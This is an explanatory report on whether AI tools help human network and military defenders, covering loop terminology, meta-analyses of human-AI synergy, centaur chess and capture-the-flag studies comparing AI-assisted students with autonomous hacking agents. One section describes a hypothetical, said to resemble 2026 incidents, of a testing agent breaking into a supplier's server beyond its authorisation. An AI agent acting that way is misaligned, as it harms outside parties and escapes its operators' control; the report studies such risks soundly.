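# Human defenders with AI tools: do they change the balance against machine threats?

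## What does it mean to augment a defender, and what should be compared?

Augmenting a defender means giving an AI tool to someone who protects a computer network, or who plans or runs military defence, while leaving the final decision to that person. The tool might sort alarms, read aerial photographs or draft a plan. An augmented team is one or more people working this way. People can also do the work without AI, and some of it can be left entirely to an autonomous agent, which is an AI system that plans and acts through many steps without a person approving each one.

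An AI tool can help a defender a good deal and still leave them performing worse than the machine would alone. Even with that help, the defender can end up worse placed against attackers than a year earlier, because attackers can buy or build the same technology.

### The work of a defender

Network defence is mostly routine maintenance, with occasional emergencies. The overview guide to the *Cybersecurity Framework 2.0*, from the US standards institute NIST (2024), divides it into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Governing means setting policy and deciding how much risk to accept. Defenders list the machines, software and outside services that the organisation uses and check them for flaws, because intruders often enter through them. They limit who can access what, install updates and keep backups, with at least one copy offline where ransomware (software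 that locks files until the owner pays) cannot reach it. They collect logs from many places and watch for anything odd. When they find something, they work out its cause and extent, contain and remove it, check that the backups are sound, and restore the damaged systems.

Suppose an accounts clerk's login is used from two countries within an hour. The alarm goes to the security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's networks for intrusions and responds to them. An analyst has to find out whether the clerk is travelling or somebody has stolen the password, lock the account if necessary, trace what the intruder opened and get the gap closed. Even a correct verdict protects much less if it comes after the intruder has moved to a second system. The interval between the first entry and that move is called breakout time.

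Military defence follows a similar sequence. Sensors such as radar or drones detect something, and people identify it. Staff officers draw up courses of action, which are plans for which forces do what, and when, to achieve the commander's aim. Then a weapon engages the target. Software can handle parts of that last stage while an operator still chooses what to hit. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), lists acquiring, tracking and identifying possible targets, pointing them out to the operator, ranking the ones selected, timing the shot, and guiding the munition at the end of its flight. AI already does some of the earlier work too. dpa-AFX's *AI On Track To 'crowd Out' Human Decision-making In Warfare*, a report on an October 2026 briefing by Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, mentions intelligence analysis,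 target identification, drone operations and running cyber-attacks. Geiss warned that the shift shortens the time between finding a target and striking it, and comes at the expense of human judgement.

Mistakes are easier to reverse in cybersecurity than in military defense. An analyst who cuts off the wrong laptop can usually reconnect it, with an annoyed colleague and perhaps some lost work as the only harm, while a missile strike can't be undone. The same error rate in an AI tool might therefore be tolerable in cybersecurity and unacceptable in military defense.

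### Two forms of machine threat

A machine threat is an attack that AI largely plans or carries out. In one form, criminals or states use AI against a target they choose. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three civilians. According to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), a New York Times investigation found that operators had directed the drone towards the station and that AI on board then picked the specific object to hit, probably the propane tanks. The evidence comes from wreckage, which held a small Nvidia computer and software that appeared to recognise targets by sight. This is a borderline case of a machine threat, because people chose the place and the AI seems to have chosen only the object.

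In the other form, nobody orders the attack; an AI agent goes beyond what its operators authorised. Suppose a company sets an agent to look for weaknesses in a test copy of its network, and the agent, in pursuit of a better result, breaks into a supplier's server outside the test. Roughly similar incidents occurred in 2026. The supplier's analysts would see much the same alarms as in a criminal break-in, at least at first. Their options would differ, though, because a phone call to the company might end the attack, and threats of punishment have little effect when no person intended it.

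### Three comparisons

Suppose testers stage 100 attacks. People alone stop 50 of them, the AI alone stops 80, and the augmented team stops 75. (The numbers are invented.)

The augmentation gain is how much better the team does than the same kind of people without AI, here 75 − 50 = 25. A manager who has to keep people in charge would value this gain. Synergy is a stricter standard because the team has to beat both people alone and AI alone. Subtracting the higher of those two scores gives 75 − 80 = −5, so this team has no synergy. If the people's role was to accept or overrule the AI, their corrections did more harm than good.

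Neither subtraction accounts for changes in attackers' abilities. A year later, attackers have better AI, and testers stage 100 of the new attacks. People alone now stop 20, and the augmented team stops 45. The augmentation gain is still 25, but the organisation stops fewer attacks with the tool than it did a year earlier without it.

This last comparison, the offence-defence balance, is usually thought of as how much an attacker must spend to succeed compared with how much a defender must spend to prevent it. A team that stops 75 attacks in 100 lets 25 through. If AI allows the attacker to launch 10,000 attempts for what 100 used to cost, the same team stopping the same percentage lets 2,500 through, even though no attack is more sophisticated. An experiment with a fixed set of tasks can determine whether there is a gain and whether there is synergy, but not the balance, because that depends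 on what attackers do next and what they pay for it.

These quantities differ in practice as well as in invented examples. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many experiments) of human-AI work in general, found that on average people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two, human or AI, did better alone. Its predecessor, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), found the same. Only 171 of the 1,955 effects that *AutoAnalysis* pooled, or about 9%, came with a measurement of the AI working alone. Without that measurement, an experiment can show a gain but not synergy.

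A claim that an augmented team "does better" also needs to be backed by two rates, and preferably the time taken. The detection rate is the share of real attacks that the team or its tools flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events that they flag. Both are needed because a tool that flags everything has a perfect detection rate but is useless. Even a false-alarm rate of 1% means 100 alarms a day on a network with 10,000 harmless events daily, and someone has to check them.

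The invented scores may justify letting the AI work alone on some tasks. But an average over 100 staged attacks can hide a rare and very damaging error, and an organisation may need a person who has the authority to act and answers for the result. Having that person may be worth accepting five missed attacks, depending partly on what the person can approve or stop.

### In, on and out of the loop

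With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before the system takes it, as when software asks an analyst before cutting off a suspect laptop from the network. With a human on the loop, the system acts and a person can stop it, so the software might cut off the laptop unless the analyst cancels within a minute. With the human out of the loop, the system acts without anyone taking part, as when the software cuts off the laptop overnight when nobody is on shift. An augmented team has a human in the loop by definition, while an autonomous agent can run with a human on the loop or out of it.

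Asking for approval takes time. If an intruder's breakout time is thirty minutes and the request waits forty minutes in a queue, even an excellent decision by the analyst may come too late. Having a human on the loop avoids the wait, but it works only if the person notices a bad action soon enough to stop it.

The Pentagon sets out its own categories in a Department of Defense directive. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention, and an operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous one that the operator can halt. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* pairs "in the loop" with semi-autonomous and "on the loop" with operator-supervised. The match is rough because a semi-autonomous weapon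 can do much of what follows after a person approves the target. For example, a missile that homes in by itself after launch can still count as semi-autonomous if the operator picked the target.

How much one approval covers can be unclear. The directive lets an operator select a group of targets, such as a formation of enemy tanks. In a hypothetical example from Just Security, a swarm of drones is on its way to attack such a formation twenty minutes after a reconnaissance aircraft spotted it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The operator selected those tanks as a formation in one place, and the directive does not settle whether the swarm may now hunt for them one by one.

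The hardware doesn't determine the category either. The American arms company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can carry out a whole mission on its own, and has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. In a 2023 interview that Just Security cites, Anduril's chief executive said the operator still makes the final call on whether to engage, which puts the person in the loop. The category depends on how the makers and the armed forces choose to run the machine, and they could choose differently in a later war. When someone reports a result for a system with "a human in the loop", it is reasonable to ask what the human approved, with what information and in how many seconds.

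Outlook India points out that the loop terms are not universally agreed legal categories, although states agreed in September 2026 on basic elements for a definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The White House has also told the Pentagon, in a memorandum, to review and update its directive.

### The teams that experiments have studied

"A person with an AI tool" covers arrangements that have little in common. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) searched three research databases for experiments on human-AI teams and selected 53 papers reporting 54 studies. They classified each team by who depends on whom, whether members could swap jobs, who leads and how information is shared, and found five types that each appeared at least three times.

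| Type | How the team works | Example | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | One AI recommends and one person decides; the person could do the task alone | Labelling photographs of dog breeds | 18 |
| Ad hoc dependency | Three or more members have different jobs, work closely together and share the lead | Two people and an AI navigator on a reconnaissance flight | 11 |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | One person and one AI go back and forth with one of them in charge, usually because neither can finish alone | A person and a search drone looking for hostages | 6 |
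| Paired equanimity | One person and one AI do the same job and share the lead | A video game of football with cars | 4 |
| Group equanimity | Three or more members do the same job and share the lead | A quiz team that has to agree on its answers | 3 |

The other twelve studies used arrangements that appeared only once or twice. Hughes and Habli argue that a lesson from one type is unlikely to carry over to another, which seems plausible given the range in the table. Advice on sharing leadership with an AI in a football game is of little use to an analyst who accepts or rejects an AI's classification of an alarm. Hughes and Habli also doubt whether the AI assistant type counts as a team, since it is hard to say how the AI is more than a tool. That hardly matters for the question of augmentation, where the case of interest is a person who takes advice from a tool and keeps the final decision.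 Researchers have also studied this case the most.

Few of the papers in the sample concern defence. Five fall under security, and two of those deal with attacks on computer networks: a game in which the player accepts or rejects a filter rule that the AI proposes, and a simulation of threat detection. The other three deal with deepfake videos, face recognition at a door and X-rays of airport luggage. Seven papers fall under aviation, military and space, including a moon-landing game and a spaceship repair task. Two reconnaissance exercises and a search-and-destroy mission in a combat video game come closest to military operations.

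Most of the teams were also very small, and thirty-four papers paired one person with one AI. In larger teams, either several people shared one AI or one person worked with several. None combined several people with several AI systems, as a security operations centre would if its analysts used different tools for email, laptops and cloud servers. Hughes and Habli also found no team with a manager outside it, and none whose members contributed separately without interacting. Results from pairs may not apply to a security operations centre. Two analysts may catch each other's mistakes about the AI's advice, or each may assume that the other has checked it.

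Evidence on prolonged use of the same AI tool is also missing. The reviewers labelled many of the studies "long term" based on whether the task would belong to a lasting job in real life, not on how long anyone had worked with the AI, so the label is not evidence about an analyst in the tenth month with the same tool.

Some of these gaps may come from the search. It covered only papers from before April 2025 that used the phrase "human-AI team" in the title or keywords, so it may have missed work on "human-autonomy teaming", and it did miss everything on the more capable agents that arrived later. The review gives a fair picture of which augmented teams researchers had tested by early 2025, but it sorted teams by structure and did not pool their scores, so it doesn't show how well those teams performed.

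## When does a person with an AI tool beat the better of the two alone?

Both of the meta-analyses mentioned earlier found that, on average, a person with an AI tool does not beat the better of the two alone. The older one, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), pooled 106 experiments. The participants did tasks such as classifying images, predicting houseprices and writing code, so the results apply to network or military defence only by analogy. Still, they suggest what a defender should measure before choosing whether the person or the tool makes the final decision.

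### What the pooled experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues registered their plan in advance and searched three databases for papers from January 2020 to June 2023. They kept 74 of 5,126 papers. Each paper had to report how people did alone, how the AI did alone and how the two did together. Many experiments tried several versions of a tool or several measures of success, so the 74 papers yielded 370 results.

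Those results came in different units. To pool them, the researchers converted each one into Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations (a measure of how widely the scores spread):

g = J × (team's mean − comparison mean) / pooled standard deviation

The pooled standard deviation combines the spread of both groups. J is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects the overestimate of differences that small samples produce. With 20 people in each group, it is about 0.98. Suppose unaided analysts judge 70% of alarms correctly, analysts with a tool judge 75% correctly, and the standard deviation in both groups is 10 points. Then g is about 0.5, conventionally considered a medium effect.

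The main results of Vaccaro and colleagues were these:

| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of people and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
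| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The estimated gain over people alone is probably somewhat too high, because smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when disappointing results go unpublished. The estimated loss against the better of the two alone shows no sign of this bias, and dropping any single paper barely changes it. But results varied enormously, and about 98% of that variation came from differences between the experiments rather than sampling noise, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular team.

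Whether the person or the AI was stronger alone made the biggest difference. Where the AI was stronger, the team did about half a standard deviation worse than the AI alone, but it also showed its largest gain over people alone (0.74). A manager who compares the team only with unaided staff may therefore be most pleased with the tool on tasks where the AI would do better alone.

The split by task type is less certain. In a decision task the participant picks from fixed options, and in a creation task they produce something open-ended. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), a press release on the research, lists detecting deepfakes and diagnosing patients as decision tasks and summarising social media posts as a creation task. By this definition, ruling on an alarm is a decision task, while drafting a course of action is closer to creation. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creation goes better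 because it mixes parts that need human insight with routine parts that AI can do. The difference between the two types was statistically significant, but the gain for creation rests on only 34 results, and its confidence interval includes zero.

Not every creation task favours the team. *Measuring Human-AI and AI-AI Teams in Multi-turn Layout Creation* (2026) found that people who instructed an AI over several turns to reproduce a target layout ended up further from the target than AI systems instructing other AI systems. Most of the shortfall was in the proportions of individual elements, which are hard to put into words. The people may have seen what was wrong but lacked a good way to describe it to the AI.

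### The override condition

In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. A little algebra shows when that helps. Let a be the probability that the AI is right. The person corrects a share c of its errors, and wrongly overrides a share o of its right answers. The team is right if the AI is right and the person leaves the answer alone, or if the AI is wrong and the person corrects it:

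team's accuracy = a(1 − o) + (1 − a)c

Subtracting a gives the team's advantage over the AI alone:

advantage = (1 − a)c − a·o

The team beats the AI alone only if (1 − a)c is greater than a·o, where a is the share of cases the AI gets right, c is the share of its errors the person corrects, and o is the share of its right answers the person wrongly overrides. Suppose the person corrects half of the errors (c = 0.5) and overrides 3% of the right answers (o = 0.03). If the AI is right 70% of the time, the team's advantage over the AI is 0.30 × 0.5 − 0.70 × 0.03 = 0.129, or 12.9 percentage points. If the AI is right 95% of the time, it is 0.05 × 0.5 − 0.95 × 0.03 = −0.0035, a loss of 0.35 points. The person is equally skilled in both cases, but the more accurate AI leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers to override.

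The break-even point is a = c / (c + o), here about 94%. If the AI reaches 99% and the person still corrects half of its errors, they can afford to override only about one right answer in 200. Even a perfect overseer could then add no more than one point. (Beating the AI isn't always synergy: at 70% the example team scores 82.9%, which falls short if the person alone would have scored 90%.)

Two tasks from one experiment illustrate the condition. Participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews in one and classified photographs of birds in the other, each time with an AI that was 73% accurate. On the reviews, people alone scored 55% and the team scored 69%, four points below the AI. On the birds, people alone scored 81% and the team scored 90%. The AI was equally accurate on both tasks, so the difference must lie in c and o. To reach 90% on the birds, participants must have corrected at least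 63% of the AI's errors, and more if they wrongly overrode any of its right answers. On the reviews, they must have overridden at least 5% of its right answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, which would fit these results.

The formula treats c and o as fixed, but they probably aren't. As an AI improves, its remaining errors may be the ones that people find hard too. A person who rarely sees an error may also stop checking, which is one form of automation bias. Both effects would lower c as a rises.

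It also counts every mistake equally. Suppose all the errors of the 95% accurate AI are missed intrusions, and catching one matters as much as avoiding ten needless laptop disconnections. The person's corrections then add 10 × 0.025 = 0.25 and the wrong overrides subtract 0.0285, so it makes sense to keep the person even though average accuracy drops. The condition then depends on the harm from each kind of mistake as much as on the error rates, and an organisation has to estimate that harm for itself.

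### Do the losses persist with language models?

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the experiments in the 2024 analysis predate frontier language models and mostly involved software that sorts things into categories. The losses may also have been fading. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall effect in either direction.

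The hint has not held up so far. *AutoAnalysis*, by the same three researchers, included only experiments with generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier set. On average, human-AI teams outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better party by 0.35 (interval 0.18 to 0.52). Leaving out outliers shrinks that loss to 0.20. AI agents did nearly all of the searching, reading and data extraction, and people checked only 30 papers at each step, so errors may remain. However, there would have to be many errors, all in the same direction, to turn the average loss against the better party into a gain.

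A defender can't tell from an average whether people have stopped catching the AI's errors or have started changing its right answers to wrong ones. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured enough to distinguish these problems in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid online raters on 3,957 items. The tasks included spotting deception and judging whether an AI agent's plan was safe. The majority answer of three raters counted as the human answer. Some raters worked unaided. Others saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, with reasons, or worked through subtasks that Google's Gemini had set out and largely filled in.

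The table puts the results in terms of the override condition, as if the raters' answer always replaced the AI's. The last column and Gemini's score when working alone are calculated from the published figures.

| Arrangement | AI alone | Raters' answer | AI's errors corrected (c) | AI's right answers spoiled (o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, unaided raters | 65.3% | 62.5% | 36.7% | 23.7% |
| Sonnet, raters see candidate answers | 65.3% | 61.7% | 20.6% | 16.4% |
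| Gemini, unaided raters | 63.4% | 62.5% | 36.2% | 22.4% |
| Gemini, raters review subtasks | 63.4% | 64.5% | 21.8% | 10.9% |

With either form of help, raters changed fewer right answers to wrong ones but also corrected far fewer errors. Raters given Sonnet's candidate answers did slightly worse than unaided raters. Those given Gemini's subtasks scored about one point higher than Gemini alone, because wrong overrides fell by half. That lead is small enough to be due to chance, and Shi and colleagues caution that differences between their groups of raters do not prove that the assistance caused them.

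For a defender, the lost corrections may matter more than the average. On detailed plans that were in fact unsafe, unaided raters were right 89.7% of the time. Their accuracy fell to 81.2% with the candidate answers and 84.9% with the subtasks, while their accuracy on safe plans rose. Help of this kind would cut false alarms but let more attacks through.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found something similar with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. On items where the model was least confident, seeing its two most likely answers raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, compared with 37.7% for the model alone. On a test set of 122 items, that 0.6-point lead amounts to less than one item. Most of the improvement came where the model's suggestion was right, and the gain where it was wrong was not statistically significant.

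*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports an experiment on managing stock in which people working with a language model scored about 10% higher than the better of the two alone. Both the people and the model also had recommendations from a conventional planning algorithm, whether they worked together or separately. The experiment covered only three scenarios, but the gain was well beyond chance and shows that people and a language model can do better together than either does alone.

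### Feedback and learning

Most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn when the AI could be trusted. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, coded how each of the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis was set up. In the typical study, participants worked through about 30 cases in one session, with no practice, and were not told the correct answer after each case. Only 10 of the 74 studies had conditions with such feedback, and these supplied 98 of the 370 results.

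Synergy averaged −0.17 without feedback and 0.12 with it. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and the evidence for a difference between them is weak. The gap was larger among teams whose AI explained its answers. Their synergy was −0.31 without feedback, with an interval from −0.48 to −0.11, and 0.30 with feedback. The second interval is wide, from −0.18 to 0.48, because only 24 results had both explanations and feedback. Until people have seen the AI get a few answers wrong, its explanations may just make it more persuasive.

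Berger and colleagues stress that this is a correlation. None of the studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so something else about the feedback studies could explain the difference. The direction of the difference stayed the same when the researchers adjusted, one at a time, for the other features in the original analysis. Most studies also reported only average scores over a whole session, which hides any improvement towards the end.

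Practice can also make a tool less useful. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, gave people an AI assistant for checking facts. As the raters improved with practice, even the best form of assistance stopped helping, and the forms that pushed them toward a verdict became harmful. This doesn't contradict the argument for feedback, since people who have learned the task may need less help, but a benefit measured early may later disappear.

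Useful feedback is also hard to get in network defence. An analyst who closes an alarm as harmless may learn only months later, or never, that it was an intrusion. Staged attacks with known answers could provide some of this feedback if they resemble real ones.

### Routing cases and combining judgments

Sending each case to whichever of the two is more likely to get it right can improve on always giving the person the final decision. Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested this on 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, each of which had to be judged accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker scored 87.7%, and the majority vote of human raters scored 80.6%. The researchers then gave people only the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. On those, people scored 71.3% and the AI 60.5%. The combined score rose to 89.3%, a gain of 1.6 points, because people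 were about 11 points more accurate on about 15% of the cases.

It rose further, to 91.3%, when the raters on those sentences also saw the search results and quotations the AI had found, but not its reasoning, verdict or confidence. Showing verdicts and confidence made people rely on the AI too much. The 62% cut-off was among the best performers on the same sentences, which makes the result look slightly better than it should, though a range of other cut-offs also beat the AI alone.

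Later attempts on more varied tasks have done worse. Xu and colleagues gained 0.4 points over the AI alone. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing, and on average the best routing rule for each scored 0.3 points below the better single source. Yet a perfect router, which always picked a correct answer when either the person or the AI had one, would have scored 78.0% with Sonnet and unaided raters, nearly 13 points above Sonnet alone.

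Calibration partly explains why routing worked on the fact-checking task and hardly at all elsewhere. An AI's confidence is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The fact-checking AI's confidence was fairly well calibrated, and people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on cases where the AI was unsure.

Besides being calibrated, the AI's confidence has to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones. An AI that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for picking out the errors. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, a randomly chosen right answer from Sonnet had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For Gemini it was 68%. This kind of routing never sends a person the errors that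 the AI makes with high confidence, and in defence those may include the intrusions that look most like ordinary work.

Another approach is for the person and the AI to judge the case separately and for a fixed rule to combine their answers. This keeps the person's view from drifting towards the AI's, and the rule can give each answer the right weight. People are bad at choosing these weights themselves. In *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, Krass (2025) interviewed Alex Moehring of Purdue University about an experiment in which more than 225 radiologists read chest X-rays with an AI's assessment beside them. The AI alone was better than about three-quarters of the radiologists, yet its assessments did not make them more accurate on average. They improved when the AI was confident but got worse when it was uncertain. They gave its assessments too little weight, and also treated them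 as new evidence, although the AI had used the same X-ray and so largely repeated what they already knew.

How much a rule for combining a person's and an AI's estimates can gain depends on how much their errors overlap. Suppose neither is biased, the AI's errors have a standard deviation of 10 units and the person's 20, and the correlation between their errors is 0.3. The best weighted average gives the person's estimate a weight of about 10% and has an error of 9.8, slightly below the AI's 10. If the rule gives the person 30% instead, the error rises to 10.5, and the AI would do better alone. Once the correlation exceeds 0.5, the ratio of the two standard deviations, no positive weight on the person's estimate helps. In practice, nobody knows these numbers exactly. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) examines this kind of uncertainty as one reason combinations often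 disappoint.

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a forecasting contest on business ventures in which no pairing of a person with a model, including the best human forecaster with the best model, did better than the best model alone. However, Shi and colleagues found that people's errors overlapped less with a model's than the two models' errors did with each other (a correlation of 0.41 against 0.60). A human second opinion can therefore be more useful than one from a second AI of similar accuracy, if the person forms it before seeing the first AI's answer.

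The person and the AI can also divide the work. Only three experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis assigned them separate parts of a task in advance, and the average synergy of 0.22 is too uncertain to conclude much from. In *AutoAnalysis*, teams with some division of labour had higher synergy, although the researchers treat this as a lead to follow up. Dividing the work seems the most natural arrangement for a security operations centre. When an accounts clerk's login appears in two countries, software can compare the logs while the analyst rings the clerk to ask where they are. The analyst then adds information the AI didn't have, rather than rereading the same logs.

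### Human-computer chess

Chess has a longer record than any of these experiments, and there people contributed less as the programs improved. In June 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a six-game match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, with each player allowed to consult a chess program during play. History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event* describes the match as the first of its kind. "Centaur" became a common name for a team of a person and a chess program.

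Freestyle tournaments let people use computers without restriction. The largest series had eight tournaments, from 2005 to 2008 (*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*). *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) reports that centaurs, or human-computer teams, outperformed both the best humans and the best machines in these events. So there was synergy, even though the programs were by then stronger than any person. The centaur players reported that they had worked out where their program was weak and where they could add something. According to Kasparov, as summarised in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), weaker chess players could make up for their lack of skill by handling several programs well.

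The person's job then changed. At first people handled strategy while the computer calculated. As programs improved, Kasparov wrote, people increasingly did "quality control", checking that the recommended moves suited their plans. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) cites this as a model for military planning tools. The override condition applies to this checking, because as the program improves, fewer of its moves need correcting and a correction is more likely to be a mistake.

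Sources disagree about when chess players working with programs lost their advantage over programs alone, and about whether that advantage is gone in principle. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) says that programs had already been too strong for human help "for years". *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* more cautiously says that tournament evidence suggests programs replaced some human skills and complemented others, and that the history is neither simply a success nor a failure. Shoresh paired a program trained to imitate human players with a much stronger one and found that the potential for synergy was still high in principle. These claims are compatible because the weaker partner may sometimes have the better move without a real player being able to tell when.

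Chess is also easier to learn from than network defence, because the rules don't change and both players know the result of every game. If people lost their advantage even under those conditions, defenders could lose theirs too. But a security tool, unlike a chess program, has only part of the relevant information, so an analyst may continue to know things about the organisation that are missing from the tool's data.

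According to Marginal Revolution, even at the peak of centaur chess, in which people play with the help of programs, the person's main role was to choose which program to follow when two disagreed. That choice matters again because today's strongest programs work on quite different principles from one another, but another program now makes it.

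## Do AI-assisted security teams beat unaided teams and autonomous agents?

In capture-the-flag contests, security teams race to break into or analyse prepared systems and recover hidden strings of text, known as flags. In the largest comparison so far, teams with AI solved more challenges than teams without it, but the teams had chosen which group to join. A randomised trial with 2025 chatbots found no clear benefit. Autonomous agents have outscored most human teams, including teams that could consult the same AI models.

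Agents were competitive by 2025, when the training company Hack The Box and the research group Palisade Research held a contest for people and AI. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), written by one agent's developers, reports that the agent had solved 19 of the 20 challenges and was in sixth place overall when they paused it after three hours. Anthropic reports that its model Claude kept pace with the fastest human team for about 17 minutes, partly because several copies worked on different challenges at once. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* reports that agents beat most of the people they faced in two large Palisade tournaments. These results do not compare agents with people who use agents.

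### A 24-hour contest at William & Mary

Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, gave the same challenges to people using AI and to autonomous agents. The researchers, from the American university William & Mary and from IBM, hosted a 24-hour contest on campus. Ninety-five people competed, and 41 joined the study. The organisers wrote all 17 challenges for the event with help from a security firm, so the models were unlikely to have seen the solutions in training. The nine easy challenges were worth 300 points each, the six medium ones 500 and the two hard ones 1,000, for a total of 7,700.

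Participants could use CTFriend, a chat assistant that ran on three of Anthropic's Claude models (Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 3.5). It suggested commands and code, but the participants ran them and submitted the flags, so they made the final decisions. Most were beginners or close to it. Thirty-four were undergraduates, 17 had never entered such a contest, and only three counted as experts by their own ratings.

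In parallel, the researchers ran four autonomous agents on the same challenges, each with the same three models, for a total of 12 configurations. An agent had up to three attempts at each challenge, with a spending limit of $3, or $10 when it used Sonnet.

The strongest configuration, a proprietary security agent running on Sonnet, solved 12 of the 17 challenges and scored 4,900 points, which would have placed it second among the human teams. Tang and colleagues give its model fees as both $96.32 and $95.32. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would have come third with 4,600 points. The top agent's running time is less certain than its score. The researchers put it at about four hours, but the average times they list per challenge add up to nearly fifteen. The longer total may include hours spent on challenges the agent never solved.

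The second-place result also comes from the best of 12 configurations, chosen after scoring. Seven of the 12 solved four challenges or fewer, and the top agent scored only 1,100 points when it ran on Haiku, the weakest of the models.

The table shows the average share of challenges solved, calculated from the published solve rates. Forensics here means recovering evidence from files, and reverse engineering means working out what a program does without its source code.

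| Kind of challenge | Human teams | All 12 configurations | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography (3) | 47% | 50% | 100% |
| Forensics (4) | 33% | 44% | 75% |
| Reverse engineering (3) | 20% | 17% | 67% |
| Web (2) | 7% | 21% | 100% |
| Other (5) | 17% | 28% | 40% |

Tang and colleagues offer thin evidence for their argument that people and agents have complementary strengths. They cite people's better results in reverse engineering, but the 10.47-point human lead they report is a total across three challenges, or about 3.5 points per challenge. Even in reverse engineering, the best agent did far better than the average human team.

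The five challenges that the best agent failed offer better, though limited, evidence that people can complement agents. No human team solved three of them either, but the published rates imply that one human team out of 43 solved each of the other two.

### What held the assisted people back

Before the contest, 80% of participants expected to work with the AI by trial and error, but they mostly delegated, typically by pasting in the whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this". They rejected fewer than 1% of the AI's suggested commands, and a median of 23 seconds passed between the AI suggesting a command and the participant reporting its output. A challenge author who read some of the logs thought that people were serving as an interface between the AI and the computer. By the override condition, someone who accepts every suggestion can't do better than the AI, and here the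 participants also slowed it down.

An autonomous agent runs a command, reads the result and tries again without a student relaying anything. Tang and colleagues conclude that poor prompts and missing context often limited the teams more than the model's reasoning did. Participants with more experience using AI for security problems succeeded in 62% of their tasks with a known outcome, compared with 27% for the less experienced. Novice AI users also received 91% of the model's refusals, and better wording would probably have avoided some of them.

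Security knowledge also mattered. The challenge author noticed that strong players told the AI what they suspected and which results looked odd. One team pointed out that a server seemed to be delaying its replies on purpose. Weaker players gave the AI too little information and then kept following it when it was pursuing a wrong approach. High-scoring teams tended to hand over whole challenges early on, perhaps to collect the easy points, and then to break the remaining ones into smaller parts. Lower-scoring teams delegated larger tasks as the contest went on.

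Some beginners did well. One participant with no background in the subject kept asking the AI to explain things, used the answers to set it better tasks, and finished with the second-highest score among people at that level. Among those who knew little about security but had used AI a lot for it, 64% reached middling or high scores, while 85% of those with neither kind of experience solved one challenge or none.

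These patterns are plausible but tentative, because participants rated their own expertise, some groups were tiny, and a single researcher classified the conversations. People who write better prompts may also be more persistent or better at programming, which would raise their scores with or without an AI.

The study also did not include a group that worked without AI, so it cannot measure how much AI improved the students' performance. It does compare students using a chat assistant fairly directly with agents using the same models, and the best agents beat most of the students.

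### Hints for a stuck agent

In the same study, the proprietary agent did better with human help. Its developers reran it on the five challenges it had failed, watching its work and stepping in when it got stuck. It solved two more, which raised its score to 5,700 points, enough to place ahead of every human team and autonomous agent.

One of the two was a program that revealed its flag only when given the right password. The agent tried to run the program, but its computer had no display, and it spent the rest of its budget trying to get around this. A person with experience in reverse engineering told it to read the program's code instead of running it. The person also supplied a list of common passwords that a firewall had stopped the agent from downloading, and later suggested looking at more of the code. The agent did the rest, including reproducing thousands of calls to a random-number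 function.

This looks like a good division of labour, and the mechanism is believable because a person can see at a glance that a missing screen is not the real problem. The agent had already had up to three attempts at every challenge, so another attempt without help would probably not have solved both.

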